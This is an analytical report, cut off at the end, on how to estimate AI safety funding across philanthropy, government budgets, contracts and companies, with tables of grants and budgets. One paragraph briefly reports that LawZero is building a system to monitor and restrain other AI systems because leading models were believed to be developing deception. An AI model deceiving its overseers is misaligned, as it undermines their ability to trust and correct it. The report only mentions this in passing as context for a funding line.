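The table lists the main published estimates. The overview in the seventh row is a survey of AI safety funding, updated in January 2025 using 2024 grant data. Manifund's table has no totals, so the last four totals listed here are sums of its rows.

| Compiler and date | Year covered | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017 | 2014 | Budgets of projects identified as AI safety, including companies | $1.75 million |
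| Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017 | 2015 | Same | $3.28 million |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017 | 2016 | Same | $6.56 million |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017 | 2017 (forecast) | Same | $10.5 million |
| 80,000 Hours, 2020 | 2019 | Spending within effective altruism, from Open Philanthropy's database | about $40 million |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | 2020 | Spending on the worst risks from AI | about $50 million |
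| January 2025 overview | 2024 | Grants from named funders, narrow definition | $111.2 million |
| Manifund, summer 2026 | 2025 | Sum of funders' rows | $541 million |
| Manifund, November 2026 | 2025 | Same, with later data | $566 million |
| Manifund, summer 2026 | 2026 (expected) | Sum of funders' rows | $1.79 billion |
| Manifund, November 2026 | 2026 (expected) | Same, with later data and two more funders | $1.85 billion |

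The $50 million figure from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, appears in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, its guide to the problem for people choosing a career. Its $40 million and $50 million figures are both round numbers meant to show that the field was small compared with the risk. They are good enough for that purpose, but the difference between them isn't reliable evidence that funding grew by 25 per cent.

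The 2024 row mixes philanthropy with other money. Open Philanthropy accounts for $63.6 million of the $111.2 million and SFF for $13.2 million. The rest includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million in research grants from OpenAI. The row is still better evidence than a forecast. An earlier projection for 2024 was $189 million, or $139 million excluding AI companies' own teams and a British government body. Its largest error was in the estimate for the Future of Life Institute. The projection assumed that a $600 million cryptocurrency gift would keep half its value when sold and be spread over ten years, which gave $30 million a year. The overview later put the institute's 2024 grants at $5 million.

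### Weak rows in the 2026 bulletin

Manifund's two totals for 2026 differ by only 3 per cent, but they are less settled than they look because larger changes to individual funders mostly cancelled out. Between the summer and November, Manifund cut its estimate for Longview by $150 million, added the Astralis Foundation, a European funder, at $100 million, and raised its estimates for SFF, AISTOF and Lightcone Commons by a combined $89 million.

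Longview's row is the least reliable. Its website showed a running total of money directed to reducing AI risk, which was $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. For the summer edition, Manifund doubled the $177 million increase to get about $350 million for the year. This assumes that the second half of 2026 would match the first and that all of the increase was newly given. The second assumption is doubtful. A member of Longview's staff said it had directed over $60 million in 2025, which would leave less than $29 million of the year-end total for 2018 through 2024. That total may have been out of date, and part of the later increase may have been money given before 2026.

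The November edition instead uses $200 million, the target from Longview's hiring materials. But if Longview had directed $177 million by June, a total of $200 million for the year would leave only $23 million for the remaining six months. At least one of the figures is misleading, and Longview hasn't published the grants that would show which.

Other rows depend on similarly thin evidence. For AISTOF in 2026, the $40 million comes from private communications, while Manifund's own Trace database lists $25 million. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an extrapolation from over $130 million in grants that the foundation said it was finalising in June. By November it hadn't published the recipients, and the programme also covers defences against biological threats and AI's effects on young people. Astralis's $100 million is planned spending from a job advertisement. According to the same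 advertisement, Astralis gave more than $30 million in its first eighteen months, but its 2025 row is blank. If some of that money went out in 2025, the table understates that year's funding and overstates the rise that followed.

SFF's row, by contrast, is known to be too high because it includes other causes. For 2025, grants to organisations that clearly work on AI total $28.2 million, or $30.6 million including those that do some AI work. The midpoint, $29.4 million, is $5.6 million below the $35 million in the table. The difference could grow in 2026, when SFF is also running separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, with $2–4 million in each. Manifund's $64 million figure excludes those three rounds, but replacing it later with SFF's total for the year would include them.

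Coefficient's row for 2025 could be too high or too low. It includes all $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, some of which has nothing to do with AI. It also leaves out grants that Coefficient hasn't made public, and Manifund doesn't know how large those are. Coefficient's own figure of $351 million doesn't resolve this, because its description lists technical safety, security and field-building but not AI policy.

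Even so, the 2025 total is much firmer than the 2026 total. About four-fifths of the $566 million comes from funders that have published their grants or recommendations, or at least a total for a named set of projects. For 2026, the grants and recommendations on public record by 1 November came to about $367 million, a fifth of the expected $1.85 billion, and the rest consisted of plans, targets and extrapolations.

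### Why the 2024 and 2025 totals don't join up

Philanthropic funding appears to have grown fivefold in a year, from $111 million in 2024 to $566 million in 2025. Comparing the two lists row by row shows where the extra $455 million comes from.

| Source of the difference | Amount |
|---|---|
| Increase in Coefficient's giving, by its own figures | $183 million |
| Different ways of counting Coefficient's grants | $163 million |
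| Funders that appear in only one of the lists (net) | $86 million |
| Changes in the rows for SFF, the LTFF and Manifund | $23 million |

Only the first line is clearly growth. The second comes from differences between sources. The January 2025 overview gives $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy in 2024, but Coefficient now reports $168 million. For 2025, the bulletin gives $409 million, which is higher than Coefficient's $351 million. Understating 2024 and overstating 2025 both exaggerate the rise.

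Two causes probably account for most of the gap in 2024. The overview's compiler used the grant database in January 2025, before many of the 2024 grants would have appeared. The overview also aimed to count research, and Open Philanthropy filed at least some of its field-building under other headings. The running total on the funder's website supports the view that the overview left out some grants. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* listed a total of more than $450 million since the programme began, while the overview's figures imply roughly $400 million by the end of 2024. Grants from the first weeks of 2025 may explain part of that difference, but they can't explain why Coefficient's current figure for 2024 is more than two and a half times the overview's.

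The third line reflects differences in which funders each table includes. Longview, Macroscopic, AISTOF and Schmidt Sciences add $115 million to the 2025 total but are missing from the 2024 table. The National Science Foundation, OpenAI's research grants and a few others add $29 million to the 2024 total but are missing from the 2025 table. Some of the funders listed only in 2025 did give more that year, but all of their 2025 money appears as growth in this comparison, including what they would have given anyway.

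SFF's row wrongly shows an increase, from $13.2 million to $35 million, while SFF's own chart shows its giving falling from $41 million to $35 million. The overview got the $13.2 million by taking $19.86 million of SFF grants in 2024 and removing those to other causes, whereas the chart covers everything that SFF organised during the year.

The best fix would be to recount Coefficient's 2024 grants by the bulletin's rule, which counts everything in the two current funds. Coefficient's older records use the former category names, so an estimator would have to match each 2024 grant to a current fund, and some old categories mixed AI with other risks. Until then, a rough conversion can be based on 2025, when the bulletin's rule gave a figure 17 per cent higher than Coefficient's own. If the same was true of 2024, the $168 million becomes about $196 million. This assumes the mix of grants stayed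 the same, but it changed somewhat. Coefficient Giving reports that its technical AI safety grants more than tripled, from $46 million to $157 million. If those grants are all part of the larger totals, everything else grew by about 60 per cent, from $122 million to $194 million.

A safer measure of growth uses only funders with a figure for both years, each counted in the same way.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 |
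|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | $351 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | about $30 million | $60 million |
| SFF, all causes | $41 million | $35 million |
| LTFF, all causes | about $5.5 million | $1.2 million |
| Total | about $245 million | about $447 million |

Longview's 2024 figure is approximate because its staff said only that the 2025 amount was more than double that of 2024. Using this figure, philanthropic giving grew by a little over 80 per cent in 2025, not adjusted for inflation. Leaving Longview out barely changes the growth rate, but Coefficient largely determines it. Combined giving by the other three funders rose from about $77 million to $96 million, and would have fallen without Longview.

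## Assigning money to the right year

A grant has an announcement date as well as commitment, payment and spending dates, and the four often fall in different years. Coefficient Giving awarded the research organisation FAR.AI a three-year grant of $28,675,000 in September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, a copy of the funder's record that lists the whole amount under that month. FAR.AI publicised its 2025 fundraising in January 2026, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. If the three years began in September 2025, the first four months fall in 2025 and the last eight fall in 2028.

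| Date | Question it answers | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | When did the money attract attention? | Press releases and blog posts |
| Committed | When did the funder decide to give it? | Funders' grant databases |
| Paid | When did the recipient have the cash? | Tax returns and recipients' lists of donors |
| Spent | When did the work take place? | Recipients' accounts |

Announcements are the easiest of the four to collect but the worst guide to how much work is going on. They also don't always come first. Coefficient Giving prefers grantees to wait until it has paid them before they talk publicly about a grant, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. Its *Our Process for Publishing Grants* adds that Coefficient sometimes waits for the grantee's announcement before publishing its own database entry. In 2015, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute named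 its winning research teams on 1 July, while Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* gives August as the award date for the $1,186,000 that Open Philanthropy contributed to the same programme.

Commitments show when funders made their decisions, so they are the best series for studying how quickly donors respond to an event. An estimator still has to choose which approval date to use. Coefficient first approves a grant conditionally, and then the legal entity that will pay it formally approves it. More than 99.5 per cent of conditionally approved grants have ultimately been funded, so the choice of date hardly affects the long-run total, but it can change the year in which a grant is counted.

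Payment usually follows approval within weeks. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* lists the median time from approval to payment in 2024 as 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 40 for nonprofits elsewhere, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities elsewhere. A British university would typically get the money in the next calendar year if its grant was approved after mid-October, and an American nonprofit would if its grant was approved after about 9 December. For grants paid all at once, the years of commitment and payment therefore differ mainly when approval comes late in the year. The gap between commitment and payment is much larger for grants paid in instalments.

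Spending is the best measure of work done and the hardest to observe. Coefficient's award documents set an effective date, before which the grantee can't use the money, and usually a termination date, by which it must have spent the money or signed contracts to spend it. An estimator who gets both dates from the grantee knows roughly when the spending will happen. However, grantees can ask for an extension, so spending can come later than planned. Grantees with restricted grants also have to return whatever they don't use, so total spending can be less than total payments.

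### The Resolution grant

Resolution is a new nonprofit that studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on successful hiring and computing needs. *Resolution*, a profile on the jobs website Simplify, dates the announcement to 9 July 2026. The grant is roughly 15 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, so the year an estimator assigns it to affects the trend for the whole field.

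The announcement gives no term in years. The second and third rows below assume three.

| Series, in $ million | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant in the year of announcement | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base spread evenly over three calendar years | 36 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Base spread evenly over 36 months from July 2026 | 18 | 36 | 36 | 18 |

The first row shows a sharp rise in 2026 and a sharp fall in 2027, and both are false. Resolution plans to keep hiring, so it should be doing more work in 2027 than in 2026.

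Three years is a reasonable assumption because Coefficient's recent awards to Epoch AI and FAR.AI both run that long. But Redwood Research's award covers two years, and so does the $50 million that Coefficient gave Kairos, which recruits and trains people for the field. With a two-year term, Resolution's base becomes $54 million in each of 2026 and 2027 and zero in 2028. A published spread series should state the assumed term beside each grant so that others can change it.

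An even spread is also likely to put too much money in the first year. When Resolution launched in spring 2026, it said it was aiming for 40–80 FTE in two years' time. Spending $36 million a year would come to $900,000 per person with 40 staff, or $450,000 with 80. Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms and needs a lot of computing power, so it could spend that much once it has grown. It is much less likely to do so in 2026, while it is still hiring its first staff. An estimator should use Resolution's own yearly budget if it has shared one. Otherwise, spreading the money in proportion to planned headcount would be more realistic than dividing it by three.

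The main series should exclude the conditional $52 million until Coefficient releases it, then count it from the release date. If Coefficient released all of it and Resolution spent it within the same three years, the yearly average would rise from $36 million to about $53 million. The base includes a small regranting budget, which needs the usual correction for double counting.

Spreading several grants over their terms creates a different false trend. The base for Resolution and the awards to Redwood, Epoch and Kairos total about $296 million. Spreading each award evenly over its term from 2026, with an assumed three years for Resolution, gives $119 million in 2026, $119 million in 2027 and $59 million in 2028. Funding seems to halve in 2028 only because the two-year awards have run out and nobody has yet made the grants that will replace them. A spread series will nearly always dip like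 this at the end, so an estimator should stop it at the last year for which funders have finished making grants.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants

An earlier programme shows how much these choices can affect the field's estimated growth rate. In January 2015, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute's president wrote in *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) that it planned to award 37 teams about $7 million over three years, with most projects starting by September. The final amount was $7.1 million.

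In its 2017 count, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the Centre for Effective Altruism dated this money by when the work took place. It assumed that the teams spent none of their grants in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and 32 per cent later. It attributed the delay to university bureaucracies, which usually take several months to process money.

The Future of Life Institute spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89 per cent of it on research grants, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) gives spending of $2.6 million for 2016, 84 per cent of it on AI research projects. Grant payments were therefore about $2.6 million in 2015 and $2.2 million in 2016, or 36 and 31 per cent of the total award. The 2017 count's percentages are almost the same but start a year later, which suggests that its compiler used the institute's payments but dated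 them a year late.

| Series, in $ million | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awarded | 7.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paid by the institute | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 (the remainder) |
| Spent, as the 2017 count assumed | 0 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

Most of the grants went to university researchers, so some delay was likely. The transfer probably explains little of it, since American universities waited only four weeks longer for their money than other American nonprofits in Coefficient's 2024 figures. After the money arrives, a university still has to set up an account for the project and recruit someone. A doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher who accepts the job in January may not start until the autumn.

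Still, zero is probably too low for 2015, because some recipients weren't universities and had no such bureaucracy. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) describes a plan to use a $49,310 grant from the institute for a year of work after September 2015. On that timetable, about a third of the grant belongs in 2015.

If all the teams had started on time and the first $2.6 million had covered the twelve months from September, about $0.9 million of it would move into 2015. That would raise the 2015 total for the whole field from $3.28 million to about $4.1 million, while the 2016 total would fall slightly, from $6.56 million to about $6.4 million. Growth in 2016 would then be a little over 50 per cent, whereas the published totals show a doubling. The field is so small that moving one programme by four months can change the growth rate this much. This scenario ignores university delays,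 which puts it at the opposite extreme from the count's assumption, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between.

### Computing and model credits

In-kind support has the same problem with dates and also a problem with prices. In October 2026, Nvidia pledged to give British researchers $50 million worth of computing a year through UK-based cloud companies. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* correctly describes the gift as computing resources, but someone who read only the headline could take it for cash.

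The AI companies' promise of up to £200 million for the UK's new biosecurity lab is even easier to misread. The main text of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* explains that this support is credits for using the companies' models and is separate from the government's £100 million. But the summary at the top of the article reads "£200 million will be invested in a new AI biosecurity lab". An estimator who copied that line would record the credits as cash and leave out the government's £100 million.

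Companies can value such gifts at list price, which is what a customer would pay. The marginal cost, which is the extra money the company spends or forgoes to provide the service, may be much lower. Suppose an AI company gives a laboratory credits with a list price of $1 million. If the company has idle machines, serving the laboratory might add only $200,000 to its costs, mostly for electricity. If its machines are already full, it has to turn away paying customers, and the gift costs it close to $1 million.

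The credits may also be worth less to the laboratory than their list price. If it had received $1 million in cash instead, it might have spent $400,000 on credits and the rest on hiring researchers. So the same gift could reasonably appear as $1 million, $400,000 or $200,000. Nvidia's pledge is even harder to value because the computing comes through other companies. If Nvidia pays them for it, the cost to Nvidia could be fairly close to the market price.

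For these reasons, in-kind support should have its own column, outside the cash total. The column should show the pledged value, the price used to calculate it and the amount that researchers actually used each year. Unused credits support no research, and "up to £200 million" is only a maximum. Recording physical units, such as hours on a particular kind of chip, also helps. If the price of an hour halves, $50 million buys twice as much computing, but the dollar value stays the same. Cash that a grantee spends on computing, as Resolution will, stays in the cash total.

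### Exchange rates and inflation

Estimators should record every grant in its original currency, even if they publish totals in dollars. To convert a grant to dollars, they should use the exchange rate on the commitment date for a commitment, the rate on the payment date for a payment, and the year's average rate for spending spread across the year.

Comparing several years requires another method, because changes in exchange rates can make a steady budget appear to grow. The estimator should first convert each year's amount to constant prices, using inflation in the country where the recipient spends the money, and then convert all the amounts at the same exchange rate, usually the base year's.

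A grant made in pounds shows the difference. In January 2025, Coefficient awarded £845,790 to a programme that trains people for technical AI safety work. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* lists the grant as about $1,037,061 at the time of conversion, a rate of $1.226 to the pound. By September 2025 the rate was about $1.35, judging by NDTV Profit's *Nvidia To Invest £2 Billion In UK Firms Including Wayve, Revolut*, which equates £2 billion with $2.7 billion.

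Suppose Coefficient renewed the grant a year later for the same amount in pounds, when the exchange rate was $1.35 to the pound and British prices had risen by 3 per cent. The renewal and the inflation rate are invented for the example.

| Method | First grant | Renewal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pounds | £845,790 | £845,790 | none |
| Dollars at each date's exchange rate | $1,037,061 | $1,141,817 | up 10 per cent |
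| Constant prices, at the first exchange rate | $1,037,061 | $1,006,855 | down 3 per cent |

The last figure comes from dividing £845,790 by 1.03, which gives £821,155 in the first year's prices, and converting that at the first grant's exchange rate. The unadjusted dollar figures show a sizeable increase, but the renewal would buy about 3 per cent less in Britain than the original grant did.

Inflation of 3 per cent barely matters when giving doubles in a year, but it matters more for budgets that stay flat and for comparisons over a decade. It also reduces the value of multi-year grants whose payments are fixed in advance. At that rate, Resolution's three payments of $36 million each would be worth $36 million, $35 million and $34 million in the first year's prices. Adjusting for inflation with a general price index can still miss changes in the cost of research. If AI researchers' pay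 rises faster than other prices, a budget that keeps up with inflation will employ fewer of them each year.

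## Counting government budgets

Dating public money is as important as dating grants, because governments usually announce one total for several years. For example, someone looking up the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 budget will find both £66 million and £240 million, but only the £66 million is for a single year.

An estimator should start with the body that does the work and look for its line item in the government's budget. The estimator should then check which years the amount covers and whether another budget already includes it. Finally, the estimator needs the outturn, the amount the body actually spent. In Britain, departments publish outturn in their annual accounts a few months after the financial year ends in March.

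AI safety bodies often have no line of their own in government budgets, because budgets list large headings and separate organisations, while most of these bodies are small units inside a department. The UK's AI Security Institute has belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for most of its life. In its accounts for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) divides £15.5 billion of spending among its main areas and public bodies. The institute has no entry, although its budget is six times the £11 million listed for the Information Commissioner's Office, which has an entry because it is a separate organisation.

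Funding for the UK's AI Safety Institute can appear under a heading few people would check. In a memorandum on its 2024–25 budget, DSIT (2024) mentions the institute under "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media sectors", to explain a £6.5 million increase in contributions from other departments. Parliament's rules require a department to put each budget under a single heading, even when the spending serves several purposes. Those contributions could also be counted twice if an estimator adds up AI spending department by department.

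Without line items, most people rely on press releases, which describe plans, and actual spending can be quite different. DSIT spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025). Individual bodies can miss their budgets by a larger percentage. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, spent £152 million in 2025–26, 17 per cent less than its allocation of £184 million. If the AI Security Institute had fallen short by the same proportion, it would have spent about £55 million of its £66 million.

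### The UK AI Security Institute

The institute began as a taskforce that the Prime Minister announced in April 2023 with £100 million of start-up money. Its job was to help Britain build and adopt safe AI, which is much broader than researching risks. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, only its safety research and testing moved across, Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. DSIT kept the work on finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI. So the £100 million is neither a yearly budget nor a figure for the institute alone.

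The earliest firm yearly figure is the £66 million that DSIT allocated for 2025–26. In its June 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, the government gave the institute £240 million. DSIT (2025) later published the yearly amounts, £60 million for each year from 2026–27 to 2029–30. According to a footnote, the money is "to maintain current operations".

The £240 million therefore meant a cut of 9 per cent from the 2025–26 level, before inflation. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the £60 million for 2029–30 would be worth about £53 million in 2025–26 prices, a fall of nearly a fifth. Readers could not have learned of the cut from the UK government's press release, *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, which gives the £240 million without a yearly split.

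The total is easy to mistake for one year's funding. A column in Mint describes the institute as the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI, thanks to "the £240 million it got from the British government in 2025", and also gives an annual budget of about £66 million. A reader could reasonably conclude that the institute received £240 million in 2025, or even £306 million if they add the two figures. The table shows how the trend changes when an estimator counts every announcement in the year the government made it.

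| Financial year | Announced that year | Planned budget for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | £100m | part of the £100m |
| 2024–25 | none | not published as a line item |
| 2025–26 | £240m | £66m |
| 2026–27 | £120m | £60m, plus any of the new £120m spent by March 2027 |

The institute's planned budget fell by at most 9 per cent in 2026–27, and it may have risen if the institute received some of the new money straight away. The announcements, by contrast, suggest that funding halved.

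The latest £120 million for the AI Security Institute, from the October 2026 package, is harder to split by year because HM Treasury didn't say how long it should last. The same announcement did give a three-year period for the AI Economics Institute. The AI Security Institute's implied yearly budget therefore varies widely depending on the period assumed.

| If the £120m covers | Added each year | Yearly budget with the existing £60m |
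|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 only | £120m | £180m |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £40m | £100m |
| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £30m | £90m |

A reasonable guess is that the funding covers three years from April 2027, since that period would end in the same year as the existing plan. Spread this way, the funding would raise the yearly budget by two-thirds. Until the government publishes a yearly split, though, an estimate should give the range of £90–180 million for 2027–28 and explain where that range comes from.

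An estimator who adds up press releases can also count the same money several times. The £240 million appeared in the Spending Review in June 2025, in the research funding announcement that October and in DSIT's annual report in July 2026, so adding all three gives £720 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the £240 million as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which also pays for public computing and a fund of up to £500 million for British AI. Recording the £2 billion as AI spending and then adding the institute's £240 million would count that money twice.

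The Alignment Project could create the same overlap between countries. When DSIT launched it in July 2025, its backers included Canada's AI Safety Institute and a Canadian research institute, so any Canadian money in the fund should be counted under Canada or the UK, but not both.

DSIT says it may move research money between years or take it away from programmes that underspend, so its published yearly budgets may not match the final accounts. These budgets also cover only research and development, so they exclude any other money the institute receives.

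The simplest way to get an outturn figure may be to ask for it. In September 2024 someone used the Freedom of Information Act to ask what DSIT had spent on the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. DSIT's *Response* (2024), sent 18 days later, put the cost at £27.7 million for the 2023–24 financial year. A similar request for the institute's spending in each year since 2023 would settle much of the uncertainty here. The summit should have its own row, because including a one-off event of that size in the annual totals would make spending look unusually high in 2023–24 and then appear to be cut the next year.

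Staff numbers are less precise than the budget figures. The annual report and the AI Security Institute website both give "over 100 technical staff". This excludes people in policy, operations and management, and it could mean 101 people or 190, so it can't show whether the institute grew between two dates. As a rough check, £66 million divided by 100 technical staff is £660,000 each, far more than anyone's salary, so much of the budget must go on computing, grants and other staff.

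### A change of department

The AI Security Institute's accounts are about to become harder to follow. In 2026 Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT and move science and technology into a larger department for business and trade. Computer Weekly reports that members of the House of Lords asked what would happen to science funding in the meantime, and one wanted assurances that the institute could keep up its momentum. In October 2026 the institute's own website still described it as part of DSIT, but by November the government's web page for it listed it as part of the Cabinet Office.

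If the transfer happened partway through the financial year, the 2026–27 accounts could split the institute's spending between the two departments. An estimator who follows only DSIT's successor would miss the spending recorded under the Cabinet Office. Adding the old department's full-year plan to the Cabinet Office's figure would count some spending twice.

Departments often revise earlier years' figures after this kind of transfer so that readers can compare spending across years. When responsibility for government cyber security moved in 2025, DSIT restated its 2024–25 outturn to match the new arrangement. Estimators should use the restated figures where they exist and keep a copy of the originals.

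British figures also need converting from financial years to calendar years before they can be compared with philanthropic totals. The British financial year runs from April to March, so calendar 2026 contains the last quarter of 2025–26 and the first three quarters of 2026–27. If the institute spends evenly through each financial year, its 2026 figure is a quarter of £66 million plus three-quarters of £60 million, or £61.5 million, excluding any of the new money.

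### The United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the UK institute, gets "just $10 million a year", according to Mint. At $1.35 to the pound, the UK institute's £66 million is about $89 million, roughly nine times as much. Mistaking the £240 million for a yearly budget would raise that to about 32 times.

The $10 million figure comes from press reports, and checking it takes several documents. Congress funds the center through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. An annual appropriations act usually gives NIST large sums for broad purposes, so any amount for a small programme is more likely to be in the explanatory statement that Congress publishes with the act. If the wording there is "up to" $10 million, NIST may spend less. Readers can look for what it actually spent in NIST's later budget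 requests.

These documents also need dates. The federal fiscal year runs from October to September, and when Congress doesn't pass a new budget in time, agencies usually continue at the previous year's rate. A $10 million figure could therefore repeat for several years without a new decision about AI safety. The center may also use NIST employees paid from elsewhere in the agency's budget. At an assumed $250,000 per person, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

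The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme for 2023 and 2024 gives grants to universities. Its planned funding was $20 million, including $5 million from Coefficient Giving. The government's share was therefore $15 million, or $7.5 million a year if both funders' money was spread evenly.

The January 2025 overview of AI safety funding lists $10 million from the foundation for 2024, half of the $20 million total. On an even split, $2.5 million of that $10 million came from Coefficient. If the overview's figure for Coefficient also included the $2.5 million, the overview counted it twice. As with other multi-year grants, researchers may still have been spending the money in 2025 and 2026.

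### The European Union, Canada and Germany

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and depends on the Commission's budget and staff. It enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models in the EU's AI Act, but it also promotes AI research and the use of AI in Europe, so counting the whole office would overstate spending on safety. A narrow estimate would need the number of people working on the risks of advanced models and the value of any outside contracts for testing them.

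Where only staff numbers are available, an estimator can multiply them by an average cost per person, but the result can fall far below the actual budget. At the UK institute, 100 technical staff costing £150,000 each per year would account for £15 million, less than a quarter of its £66 million budget. Even 150 staff would account for only £22.5 million. An estimate for the EU office based on salaries alone should therefore count as a minimum.

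Governments can also fund safety work outside their own institutions. In September 2026 LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, announced C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. LawZero is building an AI system to monitor and restrain other AI systems that act on their own. Bengio started it because he believed leading models were developing dangerous behaviour such as deception, so the work fits the narrow definition.

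BetaKit's report on the announcement gives no funding period and no split between the two countries. The total would come to C$100 million a year over three years, or C$60 million a year over five. Spending may also be uneven, because LawZero plans to set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada, hire researchers and open a Berlin office. If it has to pay for much of the computing at the start, dividing the total evenly would underestimate spending in the early years.

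Until Canada and Germany publish their own shares, an estimator can record the joint C$300 million as a 2026 commitment and leave the yearly spending blank. The separate shares should then replace the joint total, though they may be hard to find. Canada's AI minister described the investment as strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity", so the Canadian share could be in a budget for computing or industrial policy, where a search for "AI safety" would miss it.

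Proposals in the press can also be mistaken for budgets. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, asks Australia to spend up to A$100 million a year on its AI Safety Institute. The request comes from outside government, so someone who copied the number from a search result would record money that nobody had promised.

### What federal contracts show

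Procurement records list what a government buys from companies, so they can show spending that has no line item in the budget. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), the third edition of a Brookings Institution study, covers US federal contracts whose descriptions included "artificial intelligence" or "AI". A contract's obligated amount is what the government has legally committed to pay so far, and its potential value is the most it could be worth if the government used every option in it.

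| Contracts starting | Number | Obligated | Potential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion |

Obligated money rose more than tenfold between the last two periods, but the latest period lasted about 30 months and the previous one about 20. The monthly average rose about sevenfold, from $34 million to $240 million. The choice between the two value columns affects the estimate even more, because potential value for the latest period was almost 13 times the amount the government had obligated.

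None of these amounts measures spending on AI safety, because the contracts cover every use of AI. The Department of Defense accounts for 98.9 per cent of the potential value. The study groups contracts by the industry codes that federal agencies use to classify businesses. Code 54, for professional, scientific and technical services, and code 51, for information businesses such as software publishers, together make up 98 per cent of the spending. A company that tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon might have the same code as one that writes a chatbot for a benefits office.

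Some of the study's figures are also inconsistent. It counts 489 contracts for the 2024 edition but gives the Department of Defense alone 657 that year, perhaps because one number is cumulative. The potential values it gives for new contracts under the two main industry codes add up to $4.1 billion, far less than 98 per cent of $91.8 billion. Those amounts may come from the 2024 edition, or the many contracts without a code may explain the gap. The large increase in AI contracting is clear enough, but finer calculations would need the original records.

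Somebody would have to read the contracts to find safety work. Reading all 1,743 at five minutes each would take about 145 hours. A good place to start is the 424 from outside the Department of Defense, which would take about 35 hours. The result would still be incomplete, because the keyword search misses a contract for "model evaluation" if the description never mentions AI. Procurement records also leave out civil servants' salaries and research grants, and therefore most of the National Science Foundation's programme and much of the work that NIST's own staff do.

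### Spending that stays out of sight

Defence and intelligence agencies probably account for the largest gap. Some of their work becomes public when they need outside partners. Sims, in Security Matters, describes Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which started with £8.22 million of government money. Its partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. The £8.22 million is only an initial contribution to a joint project, so it is weak evidence of how much these agencies themselves spend on AI security.

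Guessing what share of defence spending goes to safety doesn't help much. If 0.1 per cent of the potential value of the US defence contracts were for safety, that would be about $91 million over the life of the contracts, or nine times the yearly budget reported for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If the share were 0.01 per cent, it would be about $9 million over the same period. The public descriptions of the contracts give no good reason to prefer one share to the other.

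Ordinary civil servants are missing because their pay comes from general administration budgets. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) mentions DSIT's separate Central AI Risk Function. Its staff may do work that fits the narrow definition, but their salaries would normally be part of the department's administration costs, for which DSIT sought £174 million in 2024–25. Many other governments have officials who write AI rules or attend international meetings on AI risk. These officials probably cost little compared with a testing institute's computing, but they could account for most of the spending in a country with no institute.

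China has no comparable published budget for AI safety. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's count of AI safety articles for 2019–2024, the number with a Chinese author was 57 per cent of the number with an American author. Chinese universities get much of their money from the state, so the government probably funds some of this research. Estimates should therefore list Chinese government spending as unknown rather than zero.

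## Estimating what AI companies spend internally

No frontier AI company appears to publish an audited safety budget, so outsiders usually estimate the size of a company's safety team and then its cost. This method gives a usable range for pay but is much weaker for computing, which can cost more than the staff and which safety researchers share with product teams.

### What the companies disclose

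The most detailed new figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Journalists have reported company-wide costs from the filing for computing, staff and stock awards, but an estimator still has to guess how much of each goes to safety.

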